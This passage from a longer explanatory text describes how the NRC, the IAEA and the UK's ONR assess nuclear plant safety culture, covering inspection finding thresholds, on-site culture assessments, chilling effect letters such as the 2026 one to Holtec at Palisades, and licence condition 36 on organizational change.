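The NRC and the industry supplied the first three steps, and an inspector has to supply the fourth. Each step is easier to observe than the one before, but it reveals less about the attitude. The crew may have stopped the test because a procedure told them to, or because an inspector was watching. A single good response also can't show that people challenge conditions "continuously". Much of the questioning leaves no trace. INSAG listed 11 questions that workers should ask themselves before any safety-related task, from whether they understand it to what they will do if a fault occurs, but acknowledged that in routine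 work well-trained people ask and answer them largely automatically.

The NRC said in 2011 that it had not developed the traits for use in inspections, and repeated this in *Trait Talk*, its series of educational leaflets. Yet by 2014 its staff were building parts of the common language into the Reactor Oversight Process. They could do so because inspectors can use the terms to describe the cause of a failure they have already documented, without rating a plant on each trait.

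### What the law requires

No American licensee has a legal duty to have a good safety culture. The 2011 statement sets out what the Commission expects, and the NRC said that it cannot enforce such statements. The common language has no more legal force. *U.S. NRC Safety Culture Policy & Oversight* (Franovich, 2024), a presentation by an NRC official, confirmed that the policy was still an expectation and "not a regulatory requirement".

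Retaliation is different because a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids licensees and their contractors to fire or otherwise punish employees for raising safety concerns. The NRC can fine a company that does so, or suspend or revoke its license. The regulation covers only part of one trait. If staff keep quiet because they think nobody will act on their concerns, the company has not broken the rule. Other binding rules also overlap with the list, such as the NRC's quality assurance regulations, which require reactor licensees to correct significant defects promptly and to follow written procedures.

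The IAEA words GSR Part 2 more strongly, using "shall" where the NRC writes of expectations, but it cannot impose these requirements on a country's operators. Its standards bind the IAEA itself and, for the operations it assists, the states that receive its assistance. Other states may adopt them in national law. The agency's review missions can compare a plant with the standards, but a manager who ignores GSR Part 2 breaks the law only if national rules impose the same duty. Britain's regulator, the ONR, works mainly through the conditions attached to each site's license.

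### Expectation or rule

During the public comment period, one person called a policy statement "largely inadequate" for setting broad performance standards. The NRC replied that it could still consider a regulation but thought a statement was a more effective way to engage those it regulates. Those it regulates range from individual doctors to the operators of nuclear plants, and some would find the same rule harder to carry out than others would. The agency also stressed that licensees bear the primary responsibility for safety. It said it would use their performance as a possible sign of cultural problems, but it "will not monitor or trend values".

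The wording of the traits is another reason not to turn them into regulations. A court would find it hard to decide whether "trust and respect permeate the organization". A regulation would need narrower terms, and licensees would then have good reason to satisfy those terms and nothing more. INSAG's account of how organizations develop also supports restraint. It places companies that treat safety as compliance with outside rules at the earliest stage, and says they reach the last stage only when most employees are personally committed to safety. But INSAG adds that compliance remains a prerequisite at every stage, so its account is not an argument against rules in general.

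In *NRC and Safety Culture*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2014) objected that if a good culture is optional, the NRC accepts a plant with none of the nine traits as readily as a plant with all nine. Lochbaum also questioned whether the NRC was in a position to lecture others about safety culture, because its own employees, in a focus group at a regional office, had described retaliation against colleagues who took complaints to senior managers and an unwritten policy against formal dissent.

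Lochbaum was right about the law but overstated the practical effect. The NRC can still act on retaliation and broken safety rules, and it can examine a licensee's culture after an event or a decline in performance, as Franovich described. His objection is strongest for a plant whose results still look good. When the commissioners approved the policy in March 2011, Vietti-Cook recorded their concern that the staff's approach to carrying it out was not specific enough.

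A country could also make only some of these expectations binding. It could adopt the duty in GSR Part 2 to commission regular assessments of culture and leave the traits as guidance. The regulator could then penalize a company for not assessing its culture, without having to prove that the culture was bad. The rule would have applied to Davis-Besse in 2000, when the plant's ratings gave the NRC no reason to ask about its culture. It would not have guaranteed a candid assessment, because a company that had come to see acid on its air coolers as routine might well have rated its own culture highly.

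## Reading culture from routine inspection findings

Because the commissioners had refused surveys and culture inspections, the NRC's staff had to look for signs of culture in the work inspectors already did. Under the program the staff began in 2006, inspectors recorded a likely cause for most of the failures they documented, and regional offices watched for recurring causes. For example, six botched maintenance jobs in a year that all came from poor planning may show that a company's managers do not take planning seriously, though one such job would reveal little.

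### From a failure to its cause

The program had four steps:

1. **Document the finding.** The failure must be more than minor, and either inspectors discovered it or it revealed itself, for instance when equipment broke down.
2. **Rate it.** On the scale from Green to Red, Green means very low safety significance and White low to moderate.
3. **Choose a cross-cutting aspect.** The inspector picks, from a standard list, the one cause that was primary or contributed most.
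4. **Count.** Every six months, the regional office counts how many of the plant's findings from the past 12 months have each aspect.

In 2024, for example, NRC inspectors at Peach Bottom reported that workers had failed to remove scaffolding after a refueling shutdown. They rated the finding Green and assigned it the aspect "work management", which covers how an organization plans and controls its jobs. The finding mattered little by itself, but it added one to the plant's count.

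The list of aspects is in the NRC's *Aspects Within the Cross-Cutting Areas* (2019), a chapter of its inspection manual. After the agency adopted the common language in 2014, there were 23 aspects in three areas:

- **Human performance (14):** resources, field presence (leaders visit work areas and correct lapses), change management, teamwork, work management, design margins, documentation, procedure adherence, training, bases for decisions (leaders explain their reasons), challenge the unknown, avoid complacency, consistent process (for making decisions), and conservative bias.
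- **Problem identification and resolution (6):** identification, evaluation, resolution, self-assessment, operating experience (learning from events at this plant and others), and trending.
- **Safety-conscious work environment (3):** a policy that supports raising concerns, an alternative route for raising them outside the chain of command, and the free flow of information.

The NRC's training text for inspectors lists 12 more aspects that they considered only in extra inspections after an event or a poor rating. These include whether rewards and sanctions favor safety, how leaders behave, and whether staff challenge assumptions. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Oversight Process' Safety Culture Approach Narrative* (2006), the original program made a similar division because routine inspections could not readily cover matters such as accountability and safety policies. The routine count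 therefore left out some of the aspects that matter most in judging a company's leaders.

It also left out many problems that licensees found themselves, because those that were Green and broke no rule did not go into an inspection report. This gave licensees a good reason to look for their own faults, but it could also keep a recurring cause out of the NRC's count. The restart at the hypothetical plant South, with its vibrating pump, would probably have produced no finding unless the pump later failed or an inspector could fault the engineer's evaluation.

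### When a repeated cause became an issue

At first, the NRC looked for at least four findings in one area whose causes had something in common. It later required the four to share the same aspect. Four such findings within 12 months made a cross-cutting theme. The theme became a "substantive cross-cutting issue" if the regional office was also concerned about the licensee's response. The NRC's 2012 manual gave four grounds for concern: the licensee had not recognized the theme, had recognized it but not taken or scheduled suitable action, had acted too slowly, or had acted but not fixed the problem within a reasonable time.

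This second test gave the region a lot of discretion. At the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, the region recorded two themes but decided that neither was a substantive issue. Pilgrim later fell to Column 4 of the Action Matrix, the worst column in which a plant may still operate.

The NRC's *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (2023) explains why the agency changed the rule. In 2014, its staff concluded that a threshold of four gave licensees too little time to act before they reached it. They found no correlation between substantive issues and a plant's place in the Action Matrix, and some licensees had several issues open for several assessments without taking meaningful action. The staff then used findings from 2009 to 2013 to set new thresholds that would identify only unusual plants.

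The new rule appeared in April 2015 in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2015). A theme now required, within 12 months, at least one of the following:

- six findings with the same aspect
- 20 findings in human performance, whatever their aspects
- 12 findings in problem identification and resolution, whatever their aspects.

A theme that appeared in three consecutive assessments became a cross-cutting issue, and the region no longer had to decide whether it was concerned. The region kept more discretion over closing an issue. It could do so while the count was still above the threshold if it had confidence in the licensee's efforts.

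The region followed up on an issue with inspections, but the issue did not bring a fine or move the plant to another column. If the issue was still open at the next assessment, the region could ask the licensee for a meeting, a written response or an independent assessment of its safety culture. Under the 2015 rule, the region could make this request no earlier than 18 months after the NRC first recorded the theme. The current manual, the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), keeps these steps and allows senior NRC officials to take a persistent issue to the company's board of directors. The NRC now counts findings only by area, because the Commission voted in January 2026 to drop aspects.

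### The separate rule for raising concerns

For the safety-conscious work environment, a single event within 18 months could create a theme. The event could be a finding with one of the three aspects, if the problem affected more than one person, or a serious enforcement action or an order over retaliation. It could also be a chilling effect letter, in which the NRC publicly tells a licensee that its staff appear afraid to raise concerns. The NRC looked back over a longer period here because fear of speaking up takes time to develop and fade.

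Until 2015, the region could open an issue only if it was also concerned about the licensee's response. The 2015 manual replaced that test with a requirement of three consecutive assessments. But assessments took place every six months, so one letter would remain within the 18-month window for three of them. A single event could therefore become an issue even if nothing else went wrong. The NRC later raised the requirement to four assessments.

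According to the NRC's 2023 review, inspectors had attached one of these aspects to a finding only three times, at Peach Bottom in 2007, Watts Bar in 2016 and Wolf Creek in 2017. When an employee keeps quiet, there is no failed test or missing record for an inspector to write up. In this area the NRC relied mainly on complaints from staff, which it followed up with targeted inspections.

### South under both rules

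Suppose South's managers often choose what is allowed over what is prudent, and this begins to cause failures. Over two years, inspectors attach "conservative bias" to ten findings: two in the first half-year, then three, three and two. They attach other human performance aspects to 20 other findings. South has few findings in problem resolution.

| Assessment | Months covered | "Conservative bias" findings | All human performance findings | Old rule | Rule from 2015 |
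|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | January–December, year 1 | 5 | 14 | Theme, and an issue if the region is concerned | No theme |
| Second | July, year 1–June, year 2 | 6 | 17 | Theme continues | Theme, first time |
| Third | January–December, year 2 | 5 | 16 | Theme continues | No theme |

Under the old rule, the region could open an issue at the end of the first year, though South's managers might persuade it to wait by showing that they had rewritten the form for postponing repairs. Under the new rule, South has a theme only at the second assessment and never has an issue. If South had received one more "conservative bias" finding in the first half-year and another in the last, its count would have been six at all three assessments, and the region would have opened an issue at the end of the second year.

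South has the same habit in both versions, but 12 such findings in two years give it a cross-cutting issue, while 10 give it a single theme that disappears six months later.

### How the Action Matrix set the depth of a culture review

Counting aspects was the NRC's least intensive way of assessing a plant's safety culture. The plant's column in the Action Matrix determined whether the NRC examined the culture more closely. The table simplifies the criteria in force from the end of 2015 until the Commission changed them in 2026.

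| Column | What put a plant there | How the NRC reviewed culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green ratings | It counted aspects and looked at parts of culture in its routine inspections of the corrective action program |
| 2 | One or two White | It checked that the licensee had considered culture in its own analysis of what went wrong |
| 3 | Three White or one Yellow | It decided independently whether culture had contributed, and could request or carry out an assessment |
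| 4 | Several Yellow or one Red | It expected an assessment by outsiders and also carried out its own |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance, with no permission to operate | It expected an assessment by outsiders |

The important difference between Column 2 and Column 3 is that in Column 3 the inspectors formed their own view of the company's cultural weaknesses, rather than relying on the company to recognize them. If the company had overlooked a weakness that could reasonably explain the failure, their procedure called for an independent NRC evaluation.

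Until the end of 2015, two White ratings in the same cornerstone (one of the seven areas of plant safety that the NRC inspects) moved a plant into Column 3. The Commission then raised the number to three. If South's pump failed and drew a White finding, and a second White followed in the same cornerstone, inspectors would have examined its culture under the old criteria. South would now stay in Column 2 until it had a third White or a Yellow.

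The staff had justified the change on the grounds that several White ratings add little risk. In 2023, the NRC's reviewers found no sign that anyone had considered how the change would affect the oversight of culture. They identified two plants that would have reached Column 3 under the old criteria but stayed in Column 2. Both had unusually many human performance aspects, enough for a theme but not an issue. One was Grand Gulf in Mississippi, where inspectors had recorded concerns about culture as early as 2016. It received three White ratings in one cornerstone within four years and reached Column 3 only after a Yellow rating in 2020. The reviewers thought an earlier culture assessment might have prevented some of its later problems.

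Some NRC staff and managers disagreed with this criticism. They argued that the Commission had tied the culture review to Column 3, so a change in the Column 3 threshold should also apply to the review. They also pointed out that the Column 2 inspection now covered causes common to several White findings. The record of Duane Arnold and Point Beach gives their position some support. Both plants entered Column 3 in 2013, and neither had significant cultural weaknesses. Under the later criteria, both would have stayed in Column 2 and avoided the review.

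In practice, the change meant that a plant had to receive a Yellow rating before the NRC would examine its culture in this way. According to the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), no plant had entered Column 3 by accumulating White ratings since 2015, and only two had entered it for any reason since 2016.

### What the thresholds produced

For the same 2025 paper, the NRC's staff counted the themes since 2015. Plants had reached the threshold for an area 12 times and for a single aspect six times. Only two cross-cutting issues had followed, one in the safety-conscious work environment and a recent one in human performance. When the staff applied the old threshold of four findings to the same period, they found 89 themes.

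The old rule would not have turned all 89 themes into issues, because the region also had to be concerned about the licensee's response. Half of the themes lasted for only one assessment, and only two licensees had the same theme for more than two assessments in a row. The staff concluded that licensees were correcting these problems without the NRC having to open an issue.

Chance could explain some of the short themes. Suppose a plant averages two findings a year with a given aspect, and they occur independently. Even if its culture has not changed, it will have four or more in about one year in seven, and six or more in only about one year in 60. After a year with four or more, the count will usually fall again whether or not managers do anything. A threshold of six gives far fewer false alarms than a threshold of four, but it also misses plants with a real but moderate problem.

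Green findings also fell by almost 75 percent between 2015 and 2020, according to the NRC's 2023 review, mainly because the agency emphasized risk more when deciding which problems were more than minor. NRC staff could not readily attribute the decline to better licensee performance or culture. Yet the thresholds were still based on the number of findings in 2009 to 2013. A plant that would once have received eight findings with the same aspect might now receive two, even if its people worked the same way as before.

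The small number of issues is therefore weak evidence that culture had improved. Some inspectors told the NRC that the thresholds were too high for the program to be effective. The counts may still have been useful below those thresholds, since the agency found that plants with unusually high counts were more likely to decline the following year.

### Why choosing one aspect is subjective

Most failures have several causes, but the inspector had to choose one. The NRC's training text shows how this worked in real cases.

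In May 2011, operators starting up a reactor pushed control rods back in to slow its heating. They inserted the rods so far that the chain reaction could no longer sustain itself, but did not notice. When they withdrew the rods again, power rose so sharply that the reactor shut down automatically. The inspectors listed weak enforcement of standards, failure to follow procedures and ineffective training among the causes. The company mainly blamed inconsistent enforcement by supervisors and managers. The inspectors classified the finding under "avoid complacency", although "field presence", "procedure adherence" and "training" would also have fitted.

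At another plant, in March 2013, a temporary crane collapsed and dropped a 525-ton part of a generator, killing one worker and injuring eight. The licensee had not properly reviewed the contractor's design or ensured that the crane was load-tested, as its own procedure required. The aspect for this finding was "field presence", because managers had not overseen the contractor adequately.

In both cases, people ignored a procedure and supervision was weak. The two findings were assigned different aspects, and each choice is defensible. But if both had occurred at the same plant in the same year, they would not have counted toward the same total of six.

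The choice of aspect could also move a finding from one area to another. In 2014, a leaking cooler forced a plant to shut down. The finding was about poor work instructions, which suggests "documentation" or "work management", both in the human performance area. The inspectors instead chose "identification", in the problem resolution area, because staff had repeatedly failed to record the manufacturer's advice to repair the cooler. Counting findings by area avoids disputes over which human performance aspect fits best, but not disputes over which area a finding belongs in.

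Inspectors attached an aspect to about 80 percent of Green findings each year for 15 years, and the NRC's reviewers took this as a sign that inspectors understood the program. The steady rate shows that inspectors were consistent about whether to attach an aspect, but not that two inspectors would have chosen the same one for the same finding. A better test would be to give several inspectors the same findings and compare the aspects they choose.

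The choice of aspect mattered most when a plant was close to a threshold, and the NRC's staff reported in 2025 that inspectors and licensees spent more effort on it in those cases. A company with five "conservative bias" findings has an interest in arguing that the sixth was about training, and it may well have a reasonable case.

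## Assessing culture directly on site

Six findings with the same cause may reflect a weak culture, a run of bad luck or an inspector's tendency to choose that cause. To tell these apart, someone has to read the plant's internal records, talk to its staff and watch them work. The NRC does this in full only at plants in serious trouble. At other plants, it can investigate whether staff are afraid to speak up. The IAEA also reviews plants in countries that invite it.

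### What brings a culture team to a plant

The NRC's most thorough review begins when a plant enters Column 4 of the Action Matrix. *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs* (2022), known as procedure 95003, covers equipment and management as well as culture. Most of the team comes from headquarters or other regional offices, so it can judge the plant independently. The team usually spends two weeks at the plant, one or two weeks away, and a final week back at the plant. Specially qualified safety culture assessors work only on culture, and the other inspectors pass them anything relevant. The team also considers whether the NRC should have caught the plant's decline through routine oversight, but the NRC does not publish that part of the report.

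The licensee first hires a third party to assess its culture, and the NRC's assessors then decide how far to trust the result. If they find no weaknesses in the work, they concentrate on how the licensee responded to it. If the third party neglected a department, the NRC holds its own interviews there. The NRC considers a complete assessment of its own, under Attachment 95003.02, only if the third party's work has substantial weaknesses or the assessors have little confidence in it. This saves inspectors' time, but it makes the NRC depend on people whom the licensee chooses and pays.

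### Checking the licensee's assessors

The NRC checks that nobody on the third-party team works for the licensee and that its members have experience in assessing organizations. The team must cover every department, including contractors, and every level of management up to corporate executives. The NRC expects a new assessment if the last one is more than a year old. NRC assessors disregard comparisons with other plants unless the company provides enough information to verify them.

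These rules exclude employees, but not a firm that hopes for more work from the licensee. In 2021, fuel melted in a research reactor run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory. NIST later hired a contractor to assess the reactor's safety culture, under a contract that also covered five other areas of work. The *Independent Third-Party Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment* (2023) rated the culture only "Marginally Effective". Several of its 12 recommendations called for outside help with coaching, training or administration, which consultants sell. An assessor in this position may be tempted to find problems as well as to overlook them.

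The NRC's main safeguard is checking the evidence behind the conclusions. Its assessors read a sample of interview notes, examine survey responses by department and check the statistics. They can comment on the questions beforehand, but they generally stay out of the interviews because their presence could affect the answers. A stronger safeguard would be to have the regulator choose the firm and the licensee pay for it.

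Surveys mislead when the people who don't answer differ from those who do. The NRC looks for about 80 percent participation when staff complete a survey in person, and 60 to 70 percent when they complete it by mail or online. Suppose that 180 of a plant's 300 workers respond, and 18 of them, or 10 percent, fear retaliation. If 30 percent of the other 120 fear it too, the true total is 54, or 18 percent of the workforce. Assessors can address this problem by comparing response rates between departments, finding out why some are low and interviewing people in those departments.

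A high response rate doesn't guarantee candid or thoughtful answers. At the NIST reactor, 96 percent of the group answered the survey, and their scores were much higher than the assessors had seen at average nuclear power plants. Many respondents had given the same or nearly the same number to all 79 statements. People graded the same traits significantly lower when the assessors later interviewed them. More than 90 percent of respondents had said they understood the term "nuclear safety culture", but only two of more than 50 people in interviews and focus groups recognized that it had to do with behavior.

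### What the NRC's own assessors do

The NRC does not run surveys in its own assessments. Procedure 95003.02, last revised in April 2025, relies on five other sources of evidence. The table gives the main weakness of each and a way to reduce it.

| Source | What the assessors do | How it can mislead | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Read a year of management minutes, along with budgets, performance reviews and bonus terms | Minutes may omit the disagreement that mattered | Ask people involved in the decision whether anyone dissented |
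| Individual interviews | Question staff and managers in private | People may give rehearsed answers | Ask for specific examples and confirm them elsewhere |
| Focus groups | Talk for 90 to 120 minutes with staff from one department | A few people dominate, and others fear being identified | Exclude supervisors, draw out quiet members and offer private interviews |
| Observation | Watch meetings and work, using a checklist | People behave better when watched | Observe many routine activities and compare them with earlier records |
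| Event follow-up | Trace one event, such as a disciplinary case, from start to finish | The event may be unusual, and memories change | Combine interviews with documents from the time |

The NRC chooses whom to interview, mostly at random from staff lists. It aims to interview about 20 percent of workers and supervisors in the departments closest to the plant's failures and 10 percent in other major departments. It also interviews every department head and the managers above them. If the company sends a substitute to a focus group, the assessors ask why.

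Random selection stops a company from sending only its happiest employees, but it can miss a small group with a serious complaint. Suppose managers have punished four people in a department of 40 for raising concerns. A random sample of 10 percent, or four people, would miss all the victims 64 percent of the time, and a 20 percent sample would miss them all 39 percent of the time. Colleagues may know what happened, but they may be afraid to mention it. The assessors therefore read complaints that the NRC received from the plant over at least the previous year.

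Coaching is harder to deal with. *Responding to Regulatory Findings* (2013), by the consulting firm ScottMadden, describes how the firm helped the power company PSEG prepare a plant in Column 3 for an NRC inspection. The work included a communications strategy with "key messages" for the plant. According to ScottMadden, the inspectors found no further problems and praised the participation and energy in the focus groups, and the NRC moved the plant to Column 1. The firm estimated that this avoided a Column 4 inspection that would have cost $100 million to $200 million to prepare for.

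This is a sales document, and nothing in it shows that anyone told employees to mislead inspectors. Explaining good safety culture to staff is also a legitimate way to improve it. But with so much money at stake, a company has a strong reason to prepare its staff for interviews, and an interviewer may struggle to tell whether the culture has improved or the staff have just been well briefed. The NRC's suggested questions help because they require specific answers. For example, interviewers can ask whether someone has ever found a problem that would delay scheduled work, how their supervisor reacted, and whether they would do the same again. A rehearsed statement about valuing safety would not answer this, and the assessors can look for records of the delay. They are not allowed to rely on a single interviewee's account unless another source supports it.

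Assessors can't promise complete anonymity. They tell participants that they will avoid attributing information to individuals "to the extent possible". They also warn that colleagues in a focus group will hear what each participant says, and that someone who describes an event involving only them may be recognizable in the public report. The NRC advises against focus groups for sensitive subjects or when participants are worried about confidentiality.

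The NRC wants assessors to observe at least 25 relevant activities in a week if observation will be the main evidence about a trait, or 15 if it will supplement other evidence. The assessors first watch some activities together and resolve differences in how they use the checklist. On one checklist, they record whether a decision rested on sufficient evidence that it was safe to proceed, and then whether it rested on sufficient evidence that it was unsafe. An assessor who had attended the restart meetings at the hypothetical plants North and South could have used this checklist to record how the plants' managers differed.

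Managers who know they are being watched may still behave better than usual. Assessors can check for this by reading documents written before the company expected a visit. If managers spend this week's meetings discussing safety, but last year's minutes are almost entirely about the schedule, the assessors should ask what changed. The NRC's resident inspectors can also say whether the week was typical.

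### How the team reaches a conclusion

At least two assessors must examine each safety culture trait independently, using at least two methods. The NRC calls an insight valid if different methods give consistent results, and reliable if different assessors get consistent results. When results conflict, the lead assessor can add interviews, document reviews or observations.

At South, for instance, engineers might say in interviews that they are free to oppose a restart. A year of minutes might show 11 requests to postpone repairs, all approved, and an observer might see the manager open the meeting with the restart date. The engineers may be telling the truth, and all 11 requests may have been sound. The assessors would then examine several of the postponements and ask the engineers when they had last said no.

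The NRC is most concerned if senior managers act contrary to any of the traits, or if several traits are weak in most departments or in one critical department, such as operations or maintenance. The team states how a weakness contributed to the poor performance that prompted the inspection, but does not give the plant an overall grade. For example, it might state that weak decision making in operations contributed to equipment failures, and the company can challenge that statement with evidence about the failures.

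Agreement between methods is less reassuring when the methods share a flaw. Frightened workers may hold back in interviews, focus groups and observed meetings, and assessors will then see no sign of trouble in any of the three. Assessors should use at least one source that staff did not produce for the assessment, such as old minutes or past complaints.

### Finding out whether staff are afraid

Most plants never reach Column 4, but the NRC can still use procedure 93100 at these plants when complaints or routine inspections suggest that employees fear retaliation. A senior regional official decides whether to use it. The NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021), a draft revision of the procedure, has inspectors review 18 months of complaints and corrective action records. They then interview individuals or hold focus groups of eight to 12 people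 from the same department, with supervisors in separate groups. They ask whether anyone received a negative response after reporting a problem, and whether any recent event could have discouraged people from speaking up.

NRC reviewers proposed in 2023 to extend the procedure to all aspects of safety culture, so that the agency could act before a plant reached Column 3. Managers agreed, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *NRC Plans Increased Focus on Reactor Safety Culture* (2023). But they refused to make culture assessments part of routine inspection, because that would go against the commissioners' instructions. They also concluded that the NRC had no authority to require an independent assessment before a plant could leave Column 2. When the NRC used procedure 93100 in the summer of 2026, the procedure's title still referred only to the safety-conscious work environment.

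If inspectors find that a group of employees is reluctant to raise concerns, the NRC may use a chilling effect letter to ask the licensee what it will do about the problem. The letter is not a fine, and the NRC can send one without finding that anybody broke a rule.

In March 2016 the NRC sent such a letter to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, about its Watts Bar plant. The NRC had concluded that employees in the operations department did not feel free to raise safety concerns. Operators also believed that people outside the control room had undue influence over their decisions. The NRC asked the company to respond within 30 days. Fear of raising concerns was especially serious in this department because its licensed operators must shut the reactor down if something goes wrong.

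### The 2026 letter to Holtec

Holtec International owns Palisades, a Michigan plant that closed in 2022 and that Holtec is preparing to restart. No American reactor has yet returned to service after closing for decommissioning. On October 13, 2026, the NRC sent Holtec a chilling effect letter along with its *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026).

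Three inspectors, including the manager of the NRC's safety culture program, examined the plant between July 20 and September 3. They reviewed records, observed activities and interviewed staff. The inspectors found no violations, and most people felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns. But the inspectors saw signs that employees in the supply chain and quality assurance departments hesitated to use all the available channels because they feared retaliation. Holtec's own corrective action and employee concerns programs already contained information that could have alerted managers to the problem, and the company's actions so far had not solved it.

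Complaints to the NRC about Palisades had also been rising. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) counts allegations from current and former workers, contractors and anonymous sources at each site. Palisades had three in 2024, eight in 2025 and 12 in the first nine months of 2026, the most of any reactor site in that period. The increase is ambiguous because a plant preparing to restart employs more people, and workers may complain more when they trust the regulator to act.

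The NRC asked Holtec to tell its workforce about the letter and to have an independent organization evaluate whether employees felt free to raise concerns. Within 30 days, Holtec had to send the NRC a plan for that evaluation, covering:

- immediate steps to ensure acceptable performance while the evaluation was under way
- how the evaluators would be independent of the affected departments
- whether the problem extended to other departments
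- corrective actions and how Holtec would measure their effect
- the effectiveness of its corrective action and employee concerns programs.

NRC staff wanted to meet the company about two weeks after receiving the plan. They set no date in the letter for finishing the evaluation.

The NRC was confident that the problem would not adversely affect the restart because supervisors and independent checks would still protect the plant. That is reasonable for many jobs, but quality assurance is itself one of those checks. Its staff are supposed to object when work or parts are not good enough, so fear among them may weaken the protection the NRC was relying on. The letter contained no evidence that this had already happened.

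The restart continued. Holtec had stopped loading fuel in September after a fuel assembly tilted out of position, and in October the NRC agreed to let the company retrieve it, as Combs reported in *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026). By November 30 the reactor was fueled and its lid was back in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

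An earlier dispute at Palisades shows why the NRC should ask workers, as well as managers, whether the new measures are working. Under a previous owner, a survey found that security officers feared retaliation for raising certain concerns. Michigan Public's *Former Palisades workers claim retaliation for raising concerns* (2014) reported that former employees accused managers of lying to regulators about attempts to fix the problem.

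### Reviews by invitation

The IAEA can inspect a plant's operational safety only if the host government invites it. It has done so through Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) missions since the early 1980s. A team of specialists, many of them from plants in other countries, spends about two and a half to three weeks comparing the plant's practices with IAEA standards. They read documents, interview staff and watch work, then make recommendations and suggestions and note good practices. A smaller team normally returns about 18 months later to check progress. The IAEA releases the report after 90 days unless the government asks to keep it confidential.

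OSART covers operations as a whole. The IAEA also used to send a Safety Culture Assessment Review Team (SCART), again by invitation, to review culture alone. It now offers independent safety culture assessments instead, which it can add to an OSART mission. These combine a survey, interviews, focus groups, observation and document review, and the assessors include specialists in human behavior.

In these assessments, the IAEA's assessors first describe how people at the plant think and act, and only then compare the description with the IAEA's standards. At South, the description might be that engineers take a manager's question about restarting on Thursday as a request to say yes. The judgment would be that this weakens the plant's protection against unsafe restarts. If the assessors started from a list of traits instead, they might record that South's managers consult engineers and count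 it in the plant's favor. Separating description from judgment also helps the plant's managers respond, since they can correct the description before anyone judges it, or accept the description and dispute the judgment.

The *Independent Third-Party Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment* at NIST followed a similar order, although it used the American list of traits. Its assessors looked for patterns of behavior within each source of evidence, compared the patterns across sources, and only then turned to the traits. Every description involves judgment, because the assessors choose what to write down. If two people describe the same meeting separately before they discuss it, comparing their descriptions at least shows where their views differ.

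Invited reviews can miss bad plants because governments and companies that fear the result need not ask for one, and those that do ask have months to prepare. The follow-up visit makes it harder to satisfy the reviewers by behaving well for only a few weeks, but it is also announced in advance. Compulsory periodic reviews would prevent governments and companies from opting out, and unannounced visits by the national regulator would give plants less chance to prepare.

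## How the UK regulator judges leadership and organizational change

British law, like American law, doesn't require a good safety culture, but it does require the holder of a nuclear site license to have enough money and staff to run the site safely, and to control any reorganization that might affect safety. The ONR, which oversees 35 licensed sites, therefore assesses culture mainly by examining a company's leaders, capability, decisions and willingness to learn. It believes a good safety culture largely results from these.

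### Four principles

Inspectors work from the ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, four of which deal with how a company is led and managed. The ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) summarizes them:

- **MS.1, leadership:** leaders oversee safety performance and maintain a management system.
- **MS.2, capable organization:** the company evaluates changes to its organization, so that they don't weaken its ability to manage safety.
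- **MS.3, decision making:** the company's processes bring conflicts between safety and other goals, such as cost and schedule, into the open and resolve them.
- **MS.4, learning:** the company learns from its own experience and from others'.

MS.3 applies to the hypothetical plant South, which restarted with a vibrating pump. An inspector could ask how South's process for postponing repairs dealt with the restart date. If the engineer's evaluation never mentioned the date, the process had failed to reveal the conflict, whatever the manager intended.

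The principles guide inspectors' judgments, while the conditions attached to each site's license bind the company. The ONR uses its own definition of safety culture because it thinks the IAEA's leaves out essential elements. The ONR's *Safety culture assessment and improvement* (2025) says that an organization has a safety culture when its underlying assumptions lead people at every level to put safety consistently ahead of competing goals. Under this definition, as under INSAG's, a company can lack a safety culture altogether.

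Inspectors have a guide for judging individual leaders, based on an academic model. According to the Hazards Forum's *New ONR guidance on safety leadership*, an effective leader in this model speaks about safety, acts safely, maintains standards, involves other people and recognizes those who work safely. Inspectors can observe most of these behaviors, but managers can also learn to do them for show.

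### License condition 36, step by step

License condition 36 turns MS.2 into a legal duty. The licensee must have arrangements for controlling changes to its structure or resources, and must follow them. The process has five steps:

1. **Record the baseline.** The licensee identifies every post and role that could affect nuclear safety, directly or indirectly. It must show that this organization is the right size, not assume that the existing one is. Under the ONR's *LC 36*, a guide reissued in April 2026, inspectors also check that the people in these posts can realistically do the work.
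2. **Classify the change.** The licensee asks how much harm the change could do if it were badly planned or carried out. It must ignore any safeguards it intends to add, and choose the higher category in borderline cases.
3. **Justify it.** The licensee explains the reason for the change, assesses the risks of both the transition and the final arrangement, and writes a plan for controlling them.
4. **Involve the ONR.** The category determines whether the licensee must notify the regulator or wait for its agreement.
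5. **Carry it out and review it.** The licensee completes any necessary preparation, such as training, before the change. It then monitors signs of strain, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs, and checks whether the change achieved its purpose.

Licensees may define the categories somewhat differently. The ONR gives these examples:

| Category | Possible harm if the change goes wrong | Example | The ONR's role |
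|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major loss of safety, on or off the site | Sale or merger of the licensee | Must agree before the change proceeds |
| 2 | Significant loss of safety across much of a site | A change affecting a whole department | Gets at least 20 working days' notice and can require its agreement |
| 3 | Minor loss of safety in one plant or department | A small cut in the size of a team | Samples the licensee's register of changes and can review any of them |
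| 4 | Little or none | New duties that add little to anyone's workload | Same as for Category 3 |

The rules also cover the board and executives. The ONR warns, for instance, that moving the head of safety off the board may deprive the board of independent advice, and that a merger may leave the board with too little nuclear expertise.

The license condition allows the ONR to order a licensee to halt a change, which the licensee may then resume only with the ONR's consent. The ONR expects to use this power rarely. Its power to withhold agreement from a particular change usually comes from the licensee's own arrangements and has no separate legal basis. But the condition requires the licensee to implement those arrangements, so ignoring them would risk a breach.

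ONR inspectors normally look for indirect signs that a licensee is short of money, such as unfilled posts, late maintenance and unfunded improvements, rather than inspecting its finances. The modification that FirstEnergy kept postponing at Davis-Besse would have been such a sign. If a licensee can't explain these signs, the ONR may examine its accounts and investment plans.

### Merging two engineering departments

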